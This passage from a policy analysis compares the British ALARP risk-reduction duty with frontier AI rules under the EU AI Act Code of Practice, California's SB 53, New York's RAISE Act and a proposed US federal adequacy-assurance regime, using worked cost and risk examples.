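|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 3rd | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 10th | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 20th | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

Every model passes when compared with its predecessor, so no company has broken its own rule, even though the total risk has tripled by the twentieth release. The third model already fails when compared with the world at the beginning.

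The Forum acknowledges this effect, which it calls "risk creep", and says that one irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone. Its members also use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found companies using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If a company can choose its baseline, it can usually find one that its model passes.

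Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with an internet search but call comparisons between successive open-weight models "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so each open-weight release raises the baseline permanently.

Some older industries use relative tests. European transport regulation has a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues mention it as a precedent for marginal risk, but it is stricter than the rule in the example because it permits no overall increase in risk. A new railway line also tends to replace an old one or take its passengers, whereas a new AI model is usually added to those already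 available.

The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards as stringent as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would discourage companies from adopting weaker safeguards than their competitors, but would not oblige them to exceed the baseline. If safeguards weakened across the industry, the standard that developers had committed to meet would also fall.

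ALARP has the same problem. If every attacker would switch to a competitor's unprotected model, a safeguard removes almost no risk, and nearly any cost is grossly disproportionate to that reduction. British practice partly guards against this argument, because HSE holds firms to recognised good practice whatever their competitors do. It also does not expect a railway operator to allow for passengers who might switch to more dangerous roads. But the argument loses most of its force only if a regulator requires the same safeguard of every developer at once, so that the only unprotected models left to attackers are those whose weights are already public.

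## 2024–2026: risk acceptance and state-of-the-art safeguards in the EU Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer frontier models in the EU to assess and reduce the gravest risks from those models, but it does not specify how low those risks must be. Under a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, each company defines which risks are acceptable and justifies its choice. This differs from ALARP because once a risk meets a company's own criteria, the company does not have to weigh the cost of reducing it further.

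### The duties in the Act

The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The category covers models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and any others the Commission designates. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, for instance by harming public health or fundamental rights, and be able to spread as other companies build on the model.

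Article 55(1), which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces in full, gives the provider four duties:

- to test the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking it to find weaknesses;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
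- to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

In this list, "state of the art" applies only to testing. The duty to mitigate is unqualified, without the "as far as possible" of the Commission's original Article 9 or the "technically feasible" of the adopted version.

Article 56 provides for the Code and requires its measures to be proportionate to the risks, whereas ALARP compares the cost of a measure with the reduction in risk it would bring. Suppose two companies' models carry the same large risk of enabling a cyberattack. A £10,000 filter would halve the first model's risk, but no available safeguard would do much about the second's. Because the risks are equal, proportionality to the risk gives no reason to treat the companies differently. ALARP would oblige the first company to buy the filter and might excuse the second from spending more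 if the risk was below the limit of tolerability.

In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the Code's drafting describe it as a voluntary tool. Under Article 55, a company that neither signs it nor follows a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories must also explain to the regulator how they meet the Act, because under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

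### Criteria that each company sets

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the rules on acceptable risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, including Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, and Marta Ziosi, who later led work on the catalogue of unsolved problems in frontier risk management.

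Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Schuett had found the same loop in the draft of Article 9. Signatories must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model.

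For each of these four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may also include risk estimates in the definitions. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The company must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it may do so in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so it can comply without producing the number that an ALARP calculation needs. This concession is realistic because attempts to produce such numbers have gone badly, but it makes companies' criteria hard to compare.

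Signatories have to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. That covers the combined risk, which separate limits for each kind of attack miss. But the chapter does not explain how to add a "moderate" risk of cyberattack to a "critical" risk of manipulation.

The Code also does not define "acceptable". The company must justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, but the Code offers no standard for judging this other than the criteria themselves. HSE's published limits avoid this circularity. The requirement to give reasons is still useful because it gives the AI Office something specific to challenge.

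### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

When a company compares a model with its criteria, it must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that users bypass.

Suppose a company considers the risk unacceptable once a model can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 45 per cent. Better prompting might add 8 percentage points, and improvements before the next assessment might add 5. The company should then treat the model as able to solve 58 per cent, just under the limit. If it expected those later improvements to add 8 points instead of 5, the adjusted score would be 61 per cent and the risk would be unacceptable. The Code does not fix the size of the margin added to the score, so a company that wants to release a model has a motive to choose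 the lower forecast.

The margin and ALARP's disproportion factor both favour safety, but the margin raises the estimate of the danger, while the factor raises what the company must spend on a safeguard. Under the Code, a company that passes with the margin included may stop there, but under ALARP it would have to apply the factor to each further safeguard it could adopt.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding. If necessary, it must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from sale. The rule makes no exception for safeguards that cost too much, so it is stricter than ALARP's weighing test alone. It resembles HSE's top band, except that the company decides where the band begins.

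The company must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it finds the risks acceptable, gives details of the safety margin and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These are close to the objective, argument and scope of a safety case, but nobody outside the company has to approve them first. The AI Office normally receives the report only by the time the model goes on the market. It may allow a company acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version arrives without delay.

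### What changed between the drafts

The second draft, published in December 2024, came closer to the British duty.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | A tier at which each risk is unacceptable, potentially in the absence of safeguards | The company's criteria for acceptable risk, with at least one tier the model has not reached |
| Comparing companies | A fixed scale across companies "where possible", following any AI Office guidance | No common scale |
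| Risk below the limit | Must be "appropriately" mitigated | No separate requirement |
| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Appropriate" |
| Safeguards against misuse and loss of control | "State-of-the-art", but proportionate to the risk | "Appropriate", and robust enough against attack |
| Protection of model weights | A named security level from RAND, an American research institute | A goal set by the company, with a list of measures |

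The third row is the most relevant to ALARP. The second draft required a company to describe the conditions under which it would not proceed, including when it had not appropriately mitigated a risk that was already below the unacceptable level. This was the closest the Code's drafting history came to a duty to keep reducing risk below a limit. South, the imaginary developer that left out a £12,000 filter because its risk was already below its threshold, would have had to explain why that was appropriate. Under the final text, it needs only to show that its risk is acceptable.

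The second draft still differed considerably from ALARP. It had no gross disproportion test, and it encouraged companies to consider "any benefits lost" through a safeguard. If a filter made a model less useful to biologists, a company could have counted that loss against the filter, but HSE would not allow this.

The change also removed one way public officials might have set the limit. The second draft expected companies to follow any guidance from the AI Office on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". The final chapter has only a general rule that companies should interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the Act. The Office could still publish guidance on acceptable risk, but no commitment in the chapter refers to a limit set by the Office.

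The third draft, of March 2025, fell between the two. According to LexisNexis (2025), it had companies define both acceptable and unacceptable risk tiers, and it dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators. These had included targets of an unacceptable tier for 100 per cent of identified risks and state-of-the-art quality for 80 per cent of the evaluations for the highest risk tier. The European Commission counted 16 commitments on safety and security in the third draft, and the final chapter has ten.

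Targets like these are easy to check, but a company can meet them without making its model any safer. The drafters explained in the second draft that they preferred an approach based on outcomes, because a fixed list of safeguards might become outdated or even counterproductive. HSE also regulates by outcome, but it judges outcomes against published limits and recognised good practice. The Code doesn't give the AI Office any such limits or recognised good practice for judging safeguards against misuse.

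### What "state of the art" means

The final chapter distinguishes two levels of practice. *Best practice* is what providers of these models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. *State of the art* is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A technique from a university laboratory could therefore be state of the art before any company has adopted it.

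The Code's definition answers much of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry about the term, because companies cannot lower the standard by agreeing among themselves to do less. If they all dropped a good safeguard, it might stop being best practice, but researchers would still know that it worked.

The Code's use of "state of the art" also conflicts with the draft European standard for high-risk systems, which equates the term with generally accepted good practice. A company that sells a frontier model and also builds it into hiring software could have to apply both meanings under the AI Act.

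The Code applies its demanding definition of "state-of-the-art" mainly to measurement. A signatory's model tests, risk modelling, risk estimation and methods for bringing out a model's hidden abilities must all be at least state-of-the-art. Its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out its criteria and procedures, must be state-of-the-art too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how hard this is to guarantee. It draws mainly on this chapter of the Code, yet METR cautions that it does not believe the example is state-of-the-art.

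The Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. It gives examples, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users, but makes none of them compulsory.

An introductory recital suggests a stricter standard than the commitments do. It says appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few methods can conclusively rule out a risk from a frontier model, so on a strict reading the exception would rarely apply. But the word "often" allows for other exceptions, and another recital requires measures to be proportionate to the risk. The recitals therefore leave room for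 a regulator to demand more than the commitments do, but they do not make clear when it should.

The security rules are much more specific. A company must define the attackers it is defending against, which must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and good existing tools. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of stored model weights. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. British inspectors treat relevant good practice in nearly the same way.

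The security rules also include a test of marginal risk, which exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption is sensible if stealing the model would give a thief nothing new, but each release of a stronger open model extends it to more companies' models.

### An effective safeguard that no developer uses

These tests can give very different results for a new safeguard. Suppose a university publishes a monitor that inspects a model's internal computations and blocks the model from helping with weapons. It works well in trials, but no developer has adopted it.

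South's yearly risk is still 8 in 1,000,000, and its criteria allow up to 10 in 1,000,000. Like the earlier filter, the monitor would halve the risk, a reduction worth £8,000 a year. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3, South would have to spend up to £24,000 a year on it.

| Test | If the monitor costs £20,000 a year | If it costs £1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice among developers | Not required | Not required |
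| The Code's acceptance criteria | Not required | Not required |
| State of the art, on the strict reading of the recital | Required | Required |
| Ordinary cost-benefit test | Not required | Not required |
| ALARP | Required | Not required |

A best-practice test is based on what other companies do, so South would not have to install the monitor, however cheap it is. The acceptance criteria would not require it either, because South's risk is already within the limit, so the monitor is arguably not "necessary". A strict state-of-the-art test would require the monitor at any price. ALARP is the only one of the four standards under which the price affects whether South must install it.

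If South's risk were 12 in 1,000,000, the Code would require South to reduce it before release, even at a cost of £1 million. South could install the monitor or choose another safeguard that lowered the risk enough. Once the risk was acceptable, with a margin for safety, South could again omit any further safeguards.

If the AI Office insisted on the £1 million monitor, South might challenge it under general EU law. Courts in the EU commonly ask whether a public measure is suitable, whether it is necessary and whether its burden is excessive for what it achieves. The Code's definition of "appropriate" includes the first two questions, and South could raise the third in court. The court could then consider cost, but without ALARP's rule that only a *gross* disproportion excuses the company.

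The Code could eventually change the answer, because it encourages companies to advance the state of the art and to recognise cheaper methods with equal or better results as advances. If several large developers adopted the monitor, it would become best practice, and South would find it harder to defend not using it. But the first company to adopt it bears the cost of proving that it works in practice, and the Code offers no reward for this beyond recognition.

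ALARP's usual difficulty with estimates applies here too, since nobody could support the £8,000 with data. A state-of-the-art test is easier to apply because it depends on whether competent researchers consider the monitor better than the alternatives. The second draft came close to this test for evaluations, defining state-of-the-art methods as those that most AI safety researchers would rank among the best indicators. Researchers can agree on whether the monitor is better without knowing the probability of an attack, but South cannot tell from their agreement whether the improvement is worth £20,000 or £1 million.

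### Outside testing

A signatory must have independent external evaluators assess its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. It may go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. In the latter case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

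Under the Code, evaluators must be financially independent of the company and have enough time, for which 20 business days is usually appropriate. They should also have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, where one exists, because refusals could otherwise hide what the model can do.

The exception for similar models is a form of marginal risk assessment, and the drafters tried to stop the baseline from moving. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards, so it usually cannot use a rival's closed model as the reference. The exception still rests on the assumption that the models of mid-2025 were safe enough, because any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having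 gone through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Outside evaluators measure what a model can do, but the company decides whether the resulting risk is acceptable. It does not have to follow the evaluators' advice, though it must report whether and how their input affected its decision. The experts surveyed in 2024 wanted accredited third parties to check whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Code partly provides for this, since outsiders produce some of the evidence, but the company judges that evidence against its own threshold.

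### How developers responded

The clearest record of developers' objections during the drafting is in the notes to the second draft, which summarise the comments the drafters received. Providers opposed strict requirements for external assessment, arguing that few qualified assessors existed, that assessments could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirements might become a system of approval before release. Other respondents wanted external testing to be mandatory.

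The drafters responded by requiring outside assessment only when a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or when it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The final text is somewhat stricter, because it makes outside evaluation the default for every systemic risk. But neither version gives the assessor a veto, so the Code has not created the approval system that critics feared.

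Some respondents also objected to an earlier requirement that the report for the AI Office match the one used inside the company. They worried that legal departments might insist on approving research first if everything staff wrote about a risk might go to a regulator. The drafters accepted this and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision. The objection was reasonable, but the change makes it harder for the AI Office to detect a report written after the decision to justify it.

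Companies seem to have objected less to the idea of acceptance criteria. *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's response to the third draft, welcomed the measure on risk acceptance because it would make release decisions more transparent. The company, which hosts many of the world's open models, objected to two categories of systemic risk and to weaker transparency overall, which it thought would hurt smaller organisations.

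The European Commission's (2025) public list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which all signed the whole Code. Google signed with reservations about copyright, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and objected to the copyright provisions and to the effect of the other parts on innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

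Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. He did not identify acceptance criteria as a problem in the statement, but his second complaint could apply to the safety chapter, since Article 55 mentions neither acceptance criteria nor a duty to stop. However, a company cannot mitigate a risk sensibly without some idea of when it has done enough, and the Code lets the company decide that itself. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, and without the Code it has less guidance on how to do so.

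Which developers signed the code is weak evidence of whether developers would accept ALARP. The signatories agreed to meet limits that they write themselves, and most had already promised something similar at Seoul. ALARP would have given them much less control over how much risk to accept.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to use powers that the Seoul commitments lack entirely, and it exercises them through the AI Office:

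- Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a company to hand over documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
- Under Article 93, it can require a company to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

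Requests for information are binding, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. They may also be the most useful of these powers at first. The Code requires signatories to be able to explain why they relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, but not to keep a list of the safeguards they rejected and what each would have cost. The AI Office would therefore have to request information to find out why South had left out the monitor.

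A company bears the burden of explaining how it complies, so a missing justification counts against it. But before the Commission can order new safeguards under Article 93, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A British inspector can object to a missing precaution without showing that the remaining risk is serious. The case for requiring South's £20,000 monitor would probably never meet the European threshold.

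A company that signs the Code can still be fined, although the Commission must take the commitments in the Code into account when it sets the amount. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission could find that a signatory followed its own framework but still breached the Act because the framework accepted too much risk. To do that, the Commission would have to specify how much risk is too much, since neither the Act nor the Code defines a limit.

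## 2025–2026: US state laws after the veto

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide how safe their models must be. New York's legislature passed a ban like SB 1047's in June 2025, but the governor then negotiated a rewrite that removed it. Neither state adopted ALARP or offered it as an option.

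### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that SB 53 sought to implement the group's recommendations. They called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". SB 53's effective date was 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

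SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost. SB 53 still selects by size but replaces training cost with company revenue. The two bills differ mainly in what they require developers to do.

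Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally;
- comply with that framework and review it at least once a year;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model;
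- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The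 definition excludes information that the public can get from other sources, but, much as in SB 1047, a rival's model does not count as one.

SB 53's definition is narrower than SB 1047's for cyberattacks. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has escaped control. SB 1047 also covered attacks on critical infrastructure by a person following a model's precise instructions.

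SB 53's definition has no figure for how likely the harm must be, unlike HSE's limit for industrial disasters, which also starts at about 50 deaths. The definition only determines which risks the developer has to write about, and SB 53 does not forbid those risks.

SB 53 does not set a required level of safety. Each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework. The developer must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release, but the law does not require the safeguards to be adequate. The closest thing to a standard is in the findings, where the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court might consult the findings when interpreting the law, but they impose no duty.

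A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, under the clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). The developer could save money by leaving out a promised $5 million safeguard and paying the penalty, unless a court found several violations or the bad publicity cost more.

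Earlier drafts were somewhat stricter. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and would have sent the Attorney General a summary. The protocol also had to describe testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators dropped both requirements before the final vote.

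In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

The software industry's trade association still opposed the bill while it was before the legislature. Its senior vice president, Paul Lekas, told the news service Stateline, in a report carried by the Kiowa County Press, that the bill was "overly prescriptive" and "untethered to measurable standards". These complaints are in tension, because measurable standards would have made the law more prescriptive. The law as enacted does lack measurable standards.

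### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger rule, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. As passed, the act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required the developer to implement "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk before deployment.

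"Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

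The New York bill would have let the Attorney General ask a court to block a violation, or seek a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for later violations. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties for breaches of its safety duties only after actual harm or an imminent threat. The New York bill had no such condition, so a developer could have been fined for creating an unreasonable risk even if no harm had resulted.

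The bill did not define "unreasonable" or list considerations for judging it, whereas SB 1047 had listed considerations for judging reasonable care. The Reason Foundation objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that this gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to determine which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the power, because the Attorney General could only bring a case and a court would have decided it. But developers would have had to guess at the standard until the first rulings, and the Attorney General alone would have chosen whom to sue.

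Like the similar ban in SB 1047, this ban differed from ALARP because it had no test of gross disproportion and put the burden of proof on the Attorney General. It was still the only rule in either state's legislation after the veto that would have limited the risk itself.

### What New York enacted

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the bill, which legislators at first found too weak to accept, and that their leaders then got her to strengthen it. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. Hochul signed the original text on those terms on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

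The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole article that contained the ban on unreasonable risk and substitutes a new one. The new article contains neither the ban nor a duty to implement appropriate safeguards, and the phrase "unreasonable risk" does not occur in it. The legislature's findings include nearly the same sentence about "due care" as California's.

The ban may have been in force for about a week. The original Act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December. The amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027 came eight days later.

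| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards the developer must have | "Appropriate" ones, to prevent unreasonable risk | Those in its own framework | Those in its own framework |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
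| Must it report a theft of model weights that injures nobody? | Yes, if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Generally not | Generally not |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

New York kept some requirements that California lacks. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act. Every two years, they must file a disclosure statement with the office naming their main owners and contacts.

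Under the final Act, a developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. This ban depends on the filing, not on how dangerous the model is. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The office can make rules to implement the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and suggests that the department may seek to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity. But the additional requirements the Act mentions all concern reporting and publication, so while the office could make developers disclose more about their thresholds, it would struggle to find authority in the Act to set them itself.

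Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul welcomed the convergence with California as a "unified benchmark" and attributed the need for it to federal inaction. Andrews also reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the stated aim when Hochul signed the final version was "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety". The final version sets a standard for disclosure and lets each company set its own safety standard.

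Even these laws may not last, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both laws could be targets.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also required developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care", in this case to protect people from discrimination, for example by hiring software. The requirement did not cover catastrophes.

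### A weak plan, faithfully followed

A large developer's framework might contain one test for biological weapons. The developer would ask each new model 50 questions about making a pathogen. If the model answered more than 45 correctly, the developer would add a filter before releasing it. Otherwise, it would release the model without one.

The developer's new model scores 40. Published research suggests that a model scoring 20 can give a novice substantial help. The filter would cost only $200,000 a year. The developer releases the model without it, publishes the score, and truthfully reports that no outsiders took part in the assessment.

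The developer has probably complied with SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, because it wrote, published and followed a framework and made no false statement. A state lawyer might argue that a sufficiently empty document is not a framework, since both laws define a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. But this document does provide for a safeguard, at a threshold the developer was free to choose.

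Under New York's June 2025 text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release. The high score and the filter's low cost would have been good evidence that the risk was unreasonable. Under ALARP, the developer would have had to install the filter unless it could show that the $200,000 cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

A duty to follow a plan can also catch a developer whose model is harmless:

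| Case | Duty to publish a plan and follow it | Ban on unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is weak, the developer follows it, and the model is dangerous | No violation | Violation |
| The plan is strict, the developer skips a promised test, and the model turns out to be harmless | Violation | No violation |
| The plan is strict, the developer follows it, and the model is still unreasonably dangerous | No violation | Violation |

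The second case gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to 20 difficult tests risks breaking more promises than one that commits to a single easy test. Both states also let a developer withdraw inconvenient commitments by changing its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither state requires the justification to be sound.

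In the third case, the developer carried out all of its strict plan and would still have broken the law under the alternative. Whether its conduct was lawful would have depended on a judgement about risk that experts may dispute and that a court might not make until long after the release. A publication duty avoids this, because a developer can check for itself whether it ran the tests it promised. It also addresses the complaint from Meta and others that SB 1047 had no agreed standards for them to meet.

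Supporters of publication can add that legislators cannot sensibly set a level of safety before they know what companies do. Mandatory frameworks make that information public, so researchers, customers and journalists can point out that a threshold of 45 is absurd. The frameworks may also matter in court, because the RAISE Act leaves other legal duties intact. People injured in an attack could still sue for negligence, though only afterwards, and the published score would help them show what the developer knew.

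Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* contrasts SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties to govern risk. The contrast is fair. Companies write their own criteria under the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Office can challenge their reasons and, in serious cases, order safeguards. Neither California nor New York has given an official that power over a developer with a weak plan.

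### From checking compliance to checking the plan

Later proposals again included outside assessment, which California had dropped from SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. Two California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, also concern outside assessment.

An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies. The audits in the early draft of SB 53 would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol. Each year, the auditor would have confirmed that the developer with the weak plan had asked its 50 questions and correctly applied its threshold of 45.

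In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made this distinction central to a proposal for federal law. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI calls the state laws necessary steps but objects that they "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". It therefore separates *compliance assurance*, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from *adequacy assurance*, which checks whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. If the federal minimum required a filter at a score of 20, the developer with the weak plan would pass the compliance check but fail the adequacy check.

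The plan would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each danger, the developer would explain why its tests were sufficient and which results would lead it to act. The framework would also have to state when the developer would stop development or deployment.

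At first, government examiners would do all the checking, with a permanent team for each developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Accredited private firms could later take over much of the compliance work. ARI would route their fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a firm's revenue could come from any one developer. The government would always decide how much safety is enough, because that is a public policy decision. This answers Anthropic's worry that, under SB 1047, private auditors would end up judging whether a company had taken reasonable care.

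Regulators would revise the minimum standards periodically and could never let the margin of safety shrink. They would use their own judgement rather than simply average what companies already do. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, regulators could require it of every developer at the next revision. HSE treats unusually high standards in much the same way.

ARI's proposal is not ALARP, because a developer that met the current minimum would not have to look for further safeguards, however cheap, until the regulator raised the minimum. The proposal also has no rule for weighing a safeguard's cost against its benefit, so an expensive measure that did little good could become compulsory, and the regulator could relax it later only if safety did not suffer. A test of gross disproportion would be one way to keep such measures out of the standards while still favouring safety.

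The proposal comes closer to British practice on the burden of proof. If the developer and the regulator disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved it, so doubt would count against the developer. Senior officials could also order a halt over dangers that the standards had not anticipated. That halt would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

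ARI argue that having no regulation is no longer an option. They claim that the Trump administration was already regularly blocking the release of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified, and note that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation. Under ARI's plan, states could still set stricter rules, and meeting the federal standards would not give developers immunity from lawsuits.

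## 2024–2026: the United Kingdom, where the duty exists but a frontier AI law does not

British law already requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and in 2024 both main parties accepted that frontier AI developers might need binding duties. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill, and Parliament had not passed one. Several people and organisations have proposed such laws, but none of the proposals discussed here would apply ALARP to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

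### A promised bill

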